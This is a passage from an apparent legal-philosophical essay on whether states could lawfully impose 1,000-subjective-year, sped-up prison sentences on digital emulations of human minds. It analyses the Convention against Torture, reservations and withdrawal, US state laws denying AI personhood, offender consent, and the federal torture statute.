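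Parfit doubts that forgetting a crime is enough to remove guilt, and considers changes of character more relevant. He adds that the cause of the change would usually matter. A prisoner who has spent centuries working to become a better person has a stronger claim than one whose mind has deteriorated, although it would be strange for a state to cause that deterioration and then cite it as a reason to continue the punishment.

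The traditional reply is that responsibility depends on identity, not similarity. Thomas Reid, an 18th-century critic of Locke whom Parfit quotes, wrote that personal identity "admits not of degrees" and is the foundation of all accountability. On this view, the prisoner in year 900 is the person who killed the child, however much that person has changed. Similarity can't make someone guilty, since a stranger with exactly the murderer's character would be innocent.

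The point about the stranger is correct, and Parfit can accept it, because the connections he relies on must have the right kind of cause, which a stranger's resemblance lacks. He also agrees that the crime was just as much the old man's, but he thinks this is as trivial as saying that every accomplice is equally an accomplice, even though some are more deeply involved than others. The reply therefore works best for people who believe, as Reid did, that identity is something beyond physical and psychological links. Even on their view, it shows only that the prisoner is still the right person to hold responsible, not that the prisoner deserves another hundred years.

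In *Punishing Wrongs from the Distant Past*, Douglas (2019) looks for a way to resist Parfit's conclusion without rejecting his account of guilt, even if nobody may punish an old offender for the original wrong. Any such strategy needs another wrong to punish. One may be easy to find in someone who has spent decades free, but a prisoner who has been in a cell since the trial has had few chances to commit one.

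The law could probably recognize that guilt can fade. *D. Parfit's Reductionism's Challenges to Criminal Law Theories* argues that the main theories of criminal law can accept that identity comes in degrees without giving up their core principles. For example, a board reviewing the sentence every 25 subjective years could consider both whether the prisoner is still dangerous and how much of the murderer remains.

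Parfit later went much further, claiming that "no one could ever deserve to suffer", as Nayfeld quotes him in *Faut-il mériter de souffrir pour être puni ?*. He still thought that punishment could be fair, a position that Saul Smilansky criticizes as inconsistent in *Parfit on Free Will, Desert, and the Fairness of Punishment*. If nobody deserves to suffer, the retributive case for a 1,000-year sentence fails from the first day.

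### Punishment for somebody else's crime

Article 1 of the Convention covers punishing someone for an act that "a third person has committed". If the emulation is not the offender, this would include the original's crime, so a government that admitted as much could not avoid the torture ban by arguing that it wasn't punishing the emulation for a crime. The lawful-sanctions clause would be little help, because it is hard to call a penalty lawful when the state imposes it on somebody who has done nothing.

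The government would do better to insist that the emulation is the offender. But a criminal court is supposed to be sure it has the right person, and here the doubt is philosophical, so no witness or DNA test could remove it. Some risk of punishing the innocent is unavoidable, and Pummer points out that giving the innocent absolute priority would rule out virtually all punishment. In an ordinary trial, though, better evidence can reduce the risk, and a mistake in one case doesn't mean the others are wrong, whereas if the biological theorists are right, every emulation made from a human offender is the wrong person.

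Courts also have little experience with the question. Toomey writes in *Legal Personal Identity* that scholars have largely presumed that private law, such as contract law, identifies people by their bodies. If criminal law does the same, an emulation of a human murderer is not the person who committed the murder. Toomey argues that private law instead relies on something closer to the stories people tell about their own lives. An emulation would tell the same story as the offender. A legislature that treats emulations as persons could settle the matter for its own courts by declaring that an emulation is the person whose brain was scanned. If a sanction must also be lawful under international law, other states would not have to accept the declaration.

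## Whether a state could legalize such penalties

Suppose a legislature passes an act to punish emulations that commit murder. A court may sentence them to up to 1,000 subjective years in a simulated prison, sped up by a factor of up to a million. The prison must provide company, work and medical care, but no prisoner may be released early. The legislators explain in the preamble that they consider ordinary prison terms too mild for the worst murders.

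Unless it violated the constitution, the act would make the sentence legal in the country's own courts, but not necessarily under international law. The government could try to defend the sentence internationally by arguing that the Convention exempts it, joining the Convention with a reservation, withdrawing from the Convention, denying that emulations are persons, or asking offenders to consent.

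### Using the lawful-sanctions clause

The simplest defense is that the act makes the sentence a lawful sanction. Whether this works depends on how a court reads "lawful":

| Reading | Does the clause exempt the sentence? |
| --- | --- |
| Lawful under national law | Yes, if the suffering belongs to the sentence |
| Lawful under national and international law | Probably not, because nobody can review the sentence |
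| Widely accepted as legitimate (Rodley) | Probably not, because no state has ever made anyone serve 1,000 years |
| The clause has no effect (Nowak) | No |

The government has its strongest case under the national-law reading, though its own preamble would weaken that case. Because the extra suffering is intended, the government would have to show that all of it is inherent in a very long loss of liberty. It might succeed if the prison were decent.

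If the sentence must also satisfy international law, the ban on early release is the act's biggest weakness. The legislature could fix this by adding a review every 25 subjective years and slowing the prisoner's mind for each one. Critics would still call 1,000 years disproportionate, but no treaty sets a maximum number of years, so the amended act would have a reasonable chance of complying. Reviews would do less to satisfy Rodley's test, because no state would have tried the penalty before.

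Even without the exemption, a court would have to find that the suffering was severe and that officials inflicted it intentionally before ruling that the sentence was torture. The preamble is good evidence of intention, and 1,000 years of confinement is good evidence of severity if subjective duration counts.

Under every reading of the lawful-sanctions clause, the government would still face Article 16's ban on ill-treatment, to which the clause doesn't apply. At most, the government could use the clause to obtain a finding that the sentence is not torture. That finding would still help it, because the Convention requires other states to arrest suspected torturers who enter their territory, but not people suspected only of ill-treatment.

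### Joining with a reservation

A country that had not joined the Convention could try to exempt sentences under the act by entering a reservation when it joined. The Convention allows two opt-outs, from the Committee against Torture's investigations and from compulsory dispute settlement. Any other reservation must be compatible with the Convention's object and purpose.

Objecting states have mostly complained that reservations were vague. The United Nations treaty record includes many objections to the reservations Pakistan made when it joined in 2010. Pakistan accepted several articles, including the ban on ill-treatment, only as far as they were consistent with its constitution and Sharia law. Australia replied that this left it unclear how far Pakistan considered itself bound. A reservation for the act could avoid this complaint by naming the exact penalty, but the country would then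 openly claim a right to do something that the treaty may prohibit. The Human Rights Committee, discussing its own treaty in 1994, said that no state may reserve a right to torture people or punish them cruelly. The government would have to answer that the sentence is neither torture nor cruel, and if that were true, it would hardly need a reservation.

States disagree about the legal effect of objecting to a reservation. *Reservations and Declarations* records that the United States objected to Pakistan's reservations but accepted that the articles would apply between the two countries "except to the extent of Pakistan's reservations", so the reservations still had most of their intended effect. The Czech Republic declared that the Convention applied in full, without Pakistan benefiting from its reservations. In 2011 the International Law Commission, a UN body that helps to codify international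 law, took a position closer to the Czech one. It recommended presuming that a state with an invalid reservation is bound by the whole treaty, unless the state has made clear that it would not have joined on those terms.

Objections may also put political pressure on a government. Pakistan later withdrew its most contentious reservations. Fiji joined in 2016 on the condition that its constitution would define torture, and that condition no longer appears in the treaty record. But Botswana has kept a similar condition since 2000, despite Denmark's objection.

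Most countries are too late to try this, because a state has to make its reservations when it signs or joins, and 176 states already belong. By UN practice, a late reservation takes effect only if no other party objects within a year. A member could also leave and rejoin with a reservation. Trinidad and Tobago did this in 1998 with a different treaty, the protocol that lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee, to exclude complaints from prisoners on death row. The Committee ruled the reservation invalid in 1999, and the country left the protocol again in 2000.

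### Leaving the Convention

Under Article 31, a state can leave the Convention by writing to the UN Secretary-General, though none seems to have done so. Withdrawal takes effect a year after the letter arrives, and the state remains responsible for anything it did before then.

A government that left the Convention against Torture would no longer have to report to the Committee against Torture, and Article 16 would stop binding it. But torture would still be illegal under customary international law, the rules that states generally follow and accept as binding even without a treaty. The International Court of Justice said in 2012, in a case between Belgium and Senegal, that the ban on torture is also a peremptory norm. No treaty or statute can override such a norm, and a state can't exempt itself by persistently objecting.

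The customary ban would clearly prohibit some ways of carrying out a 1,000-year sentence, such as simulating burning or leaving a prisoner in an empty simulation for centuries, because officials could not describe the suffering as mere loss of liberty. The decent prison that the act requires is a harder case. International courts have taken much of their definition of torture from Article 1 of the Convention, so leaving the Convention would not have improved the government's position. It could still make its argument about lawful sanctions, but would face the same replies.

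Leaving a treaty might help a state a little more with ill-treatment than with torture. Most international lawyers think custom also prohibits ill-treatment, but it is less clear that this ban is peremptory. The International Law Commission's 2022 list of peremptory norms includes the ban on torture and doesn't mention ill-treatment, though the Commission said the list was incomplete.

Even so, leaving only the Convention against Torture would achieve very little, because most countries also belong to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which bans both torture and ill-treatment and has no exception for lawful sanctions. The Covenant has no withdrawal clause, and after North Korea tried to leave in 1997, the Human Rights Committee concluded that international law does not allow states to withdraw from it. A European government would also have to leave the European Convention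 on Human Rights, which requires six months' notice.

### Denying that the prisoner is a person

Article 1 of the Convention defines torture as suffering inflicted on "a person", so the government could claim that an emulation isn't one. Several American states have passed laws that might seem to help, although their sponsors were thinking about chatbots, rivers and farm animals. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states that have introduced or enacted such laws. This was the position by late 2026 in the states where the outcome is clearest:

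| State | Status | Effect on AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | Nobody may grant it personhood |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | No government body may grant it legal personhood or recognize it as having any |
| Tennessee | Law since April 2026 | "Person" in the state code excludes AI, algorithms, software programs, hardware and machines |
| Oklahoma | Passed by the House in March 2026, apparently not enacted | It would not be a person |
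| Ohio | Bill, unlikely to pass in 2026 | The law would not consider it conscious or self-aware |
| Kentucky | Bill announced in September 2026 | It would not be a person |

In *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, the legal scholar Matthew Liebman (2026) traces how the first two came about. The sponsor of Idaho's law warned colleagues about robot sex workers with employment rights. Her first draft denied personhood to "animals", which would have included humans, so her second draft said "nonhuman animals". North Dakota is often counted with these states, but Liebman explains that its legislators removed the prohibition before passing their bill and left only a general definition of "person".

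The other states' laws and bills are newer. The wording of Tennessee's comes from the legislative tracker FastDemocracy (2025). According to the law firm Orrick, it also excludes AI from the terms "human being", "life" and "natural person". Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 for its bill, but HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that the sponsor, Cody Maynard, was already considering how to bring some of his ideas back. Ohio probably won't pass any AI regulation before its legislators' December deadline, according to Trau's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* (2026). Kentucky's bill would also stop people from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

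None of these laws mentions emulations. An emulation's lawyer could argue in Idaho or Utah that a copy of a human mind is not artificial intelligence. That argument would be much harder to make in Tennessee, because an emulation is still a software program.

But the government also wants to convict the emulation of murder. On what Liebman calls the orthodox theory, a legal person is anything that has legal rights or duties. A murder conviction implies that the emulation had a duty not to kill, so it treats the emulation as a legal person. Liebman adds that criminal liability for AI might require a right to due process. Tennessee's definition would create a more basic problem, because if a crime is something that a "person" does, a program that isn't a person can't commit one.

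A sentence of 1,000 subjective years is a punishment only if the prisoner experiences them. The government might reply that criminal responsibility doesn't require a mind, since courts convict corporations, but a fine takes a company's money whether or not the company feels anything. If Ohio's bill became law and covered emulations, the state would be officially committed to the view that its prisoner experienced nothing.

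American slave codes contained a similar contradiction, since they treated enslaved people as property but also punished them for crimes. In *The Federalist* No. 54, James Madison observed that a law that punishes a slave for violence against others regards the slave as "a moral person". His observation supports the argument that a government can't consistently convict an emulation and deny that anyone is being punished. But the slave codes also show that a powerful government can remain inconsistent for a long time.

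A more careful government could drop the trial, call the emulation a dangerous machine and describe the 1,000 years as storage. The lawful-sanctions exception would then not apply, because there would be no sanction. The government would also have no reason to speed up the machine, since storing the emulation does not require it to experience more time.

International judges would still have to decide whether "person" in Article 1 includes an emulation. No court has ruled on this, and the drafters presumably had only human beings in mind. But if one state can't define "lawful" for all the others, it shouldn't be able to define "person" for them either. If the government argued that an emulation isn't a person, the best evidence against it would be that it had convicted the emulation of murder, because that conviction treats the emulation as a person who can be held responsible for a crime.

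Most of the debate about these laws concerns other issues. Maynard told SAN, in *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, that he wanted to stop companies from blaming accidents on their AI. In The Regulatory Review, Tony Rost doesn't object to that aim but complains that none of the laws expires or requires legislators to review it as the science changes. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes that Idaho and Utah have also adopted laws declaring that embryos are people. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, is challenging Utah's law denying AI personhood in court as a breach of the separation of powers.

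### Asking the offender to agree

Suppose instead that the government lets convicted emulations choose between 30 calendar years in prison at normal speed and 30 subjective years at a million times that speed, which would take about 16 minutes. Many would probably choose the faster sentence because, like the ten-year term served in five minutes, it would let them return to their families almost immediately. The government could also offer the full 1,000 subjective years as the alternative to 30 calendar years, and someone with a dying parent might accept even that.

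American law lets defendants give up major rights by pleading guilty, including the rights to a jury trial, to question witnesses and to remain silent. Prosecutors can put heavy pressure on them to do so. In *Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978), the Supreme Court allowed a prosecutor to carry out a threat to charge a man as a repeat offender after he refused a plea offer of five years. The man was accused of forging a check for $88.30 and received a life sentence.

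The most useful precedent for the government is *Stewart v. LaGrand* (1999). Arizona let Walter LaGrand choose between lethal injection and lethal gas. He chose gas, then argued that it was cruel and unusual. The Supreme Court held that he had given up the right to object by choosing it. An American state could argue that an emulation that chose the faster sentence had also given up that right.

Other courts have refused to treat consent as decisive. In 1985 the Supreme Court of South Carolina ruled that a judge could not offer to suspend three rapists' 30-year sentences if they agreed to surgical castration. It held that castration was mutilation and therefore cruel and unusual. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 1971 that people don't lose the protection of the right to liberty just because they handed themselves over to be detained. The Council of Europe's anti-torture committee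 has also called the surgical castration of detained sex offenders in the Czech Republic degrading, although the men had formally consented.

Apart from LaGrand's case, these decisions are consistent with the rule that an offender can choose between acceptable punishments but can't make an unacceptable one acceptable by choosing it. The 16-minute sentence fits this rule well, because it contains no more imprisonment than the ordinary one and the offender has an obvious reason to want it. Consent would also help to justify the loss of visits, which is hard to defend when the state imposes it. The 1,000-year sentence fits the rule poorly, because it has almost no justification apart from consent.

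A human offender would also have to consent to the scan, because the first scans would be medical experiments, which the Covenant prohibits without the subject's free consent. In *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health* (1973), a Michigan court held that a man whom the state had confined for many years could not validly consent to experimental brain surgery. The judges thought confinement made a free choice too difficult when the operation was so dangerous and its benefits so uncertain. A scan that destroyed the brain would be even harder to justify. An offender who was already an emulation would not need a scan, so this problem would not arise.

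Patients can normally withdraw consent during treatment, and a sped-up prisoner should be able to do the same. No human could respond in time, so the prison's software would have to ask the prisoner every subjective month whether they still consent, and return them to normal speed as soon as they said no.

Letting prisoners change their minds works well for the 30-year term, because one who withdrew after ten years would serve the other 20 at normal speed. But it would undo the 1,000-year term, because a prisoner who withdrew from that bargain should return to the 30-year alternative, with credit for time served. Anyone who had served 30 subjective years could then withdraw and go free. The government could hold them for the other 970 years only by refusing to let them change their minds, relying on a decision they might have regretted for centuries.

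### The federal torture statute

The United States made torture a federal crime in 1994 to carry out its obligations under the Convention. The U.S. Code's *Chapter 113C—Torture* defines torture as an act committed under color of law (with official authority) and specifically intended to inflict severe pain or suffering on a person in the offender's custody. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison, or death or life imprisonment if the victim dies. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel has noted that Congress may have defined torture differently from some everyday uses of the word.

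The statute has its own exclusion for suffering "incidental to lawful sanctions", which omits the Convention's words "arising only from" and "inherent in". A court would probably read "incidental to" as covering both the loss of liberty in a prison sentence and its by-products, since it would be strange to excuse only the by-products. The statute doesn't specify whose law makes a sanction lawful, and it omits the limit in the statement the US made when joining the Convention.

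As in that statement, mental suffering counts only if it involves "prolonged mental harm" from one of four causes. Three are threats or acts of violence. The fourth is giving or threatening to give someone mind-altering substances, or using "other procedures calculated to disrupt profoundly the senses or the personality". In *Personality Disruption as Mental Torture*, Luban and Newell (2020) argue that these words describe precisely what the CIA did to prisoners after the September 11, 2001 attacks.

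The pill that Roache imagined would fit this part of the statute well, since it would be a mind-altering substance intended to disturb a person's sense of time. Speeding up an emulation fits less well. It would profoundly disrupt the emulation's senses in an ordinary cell, but not in a simulated prison that runs at the same speed as its inmates. Centuries of imprisonment might well change someone's personality too, but a prosecutor would have to prove that officials had planned the procedure to have that effect.

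A prosecutor would also have to show that the mental harm was prolonged, which American government lawyers once argued meant months or even years. This requirement applies to the harm rather than the sentence, which weakens the government's possible defense that the whole sentence lasts only nine hours. A prisoner who came out badly damaged could still be ill years later, in both subjective and external time.

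The statute would not cover a prison in Ohio or Texas, because the federal crime is limited to torture committed outside the United States. It could apply to an American official who ran the sentence on computers in another country, or to a foreign official who later visited the United States, whatever the victim's nationality. Prosecutors have rarely used it. They won their first conviction in 2008, against a son of former Liberian president Charles Taylor, for torturing people in Liberia.

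### Who could stop it

A court in the prisoner's own country would be in the best position to act, because it could block the sentence before it began. In the United States, the prisoner would have to rely mainly on the Constitution. The government declared when it joined the Convention against Torture that Articles 1 to 16 are not self-executing, which means people can't enforce them directly in American courts.

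The Committee against Torture has much weaker powers. It questions governments about their periodic reports and makes recommendations, which governments can ignore. It can consider a prisoner's complaint only if the state has agreed to such complaints, and its decisions on them are not legally binding. It can ask a government to postpone a punishment while it considers a case, but if the digital mind were run at full speed, the sentence could be over before the request arrived.

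The Committee can also investigate systematic torture without a complaint, but more than fifteen states have opted out of such inquiries, including China, Israel, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. The United Nations record shows that some states still opt out when they join, as Dominica did in December 2024.

The International Court of Justice can make binding rulings, but it has no police to enforce them. Only another state can bring a case there under the Convention, and many parties have opted out of the Court's jurisdiction. Syria had opted out only of the Committee's investigations, so Canada and the Netherlands were able to sue it over torture in 2023. That November, the Court ordered Syria to take all measures within its power to prevent torture.

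Officials responsible for the sentence would be at greater risk from foreign police. The Convention requires every party to prosecute or extradite suspected torturers found on its territory. British police arrested Chile's former dictator Augusto Pinochet in London in 1998, and Britain's highest court ruled that he was not immune from extradition for torture, although the government later sent him home because of his health. A prison governor who ran 1,000-year sentences might be safe from prosecution at home but still risk arrest abroad. But the duty to prosecute or extradite covers only torture, so the governor could probably travel freely if foreign courts decided that the sentence was ill-treatment short of torture.
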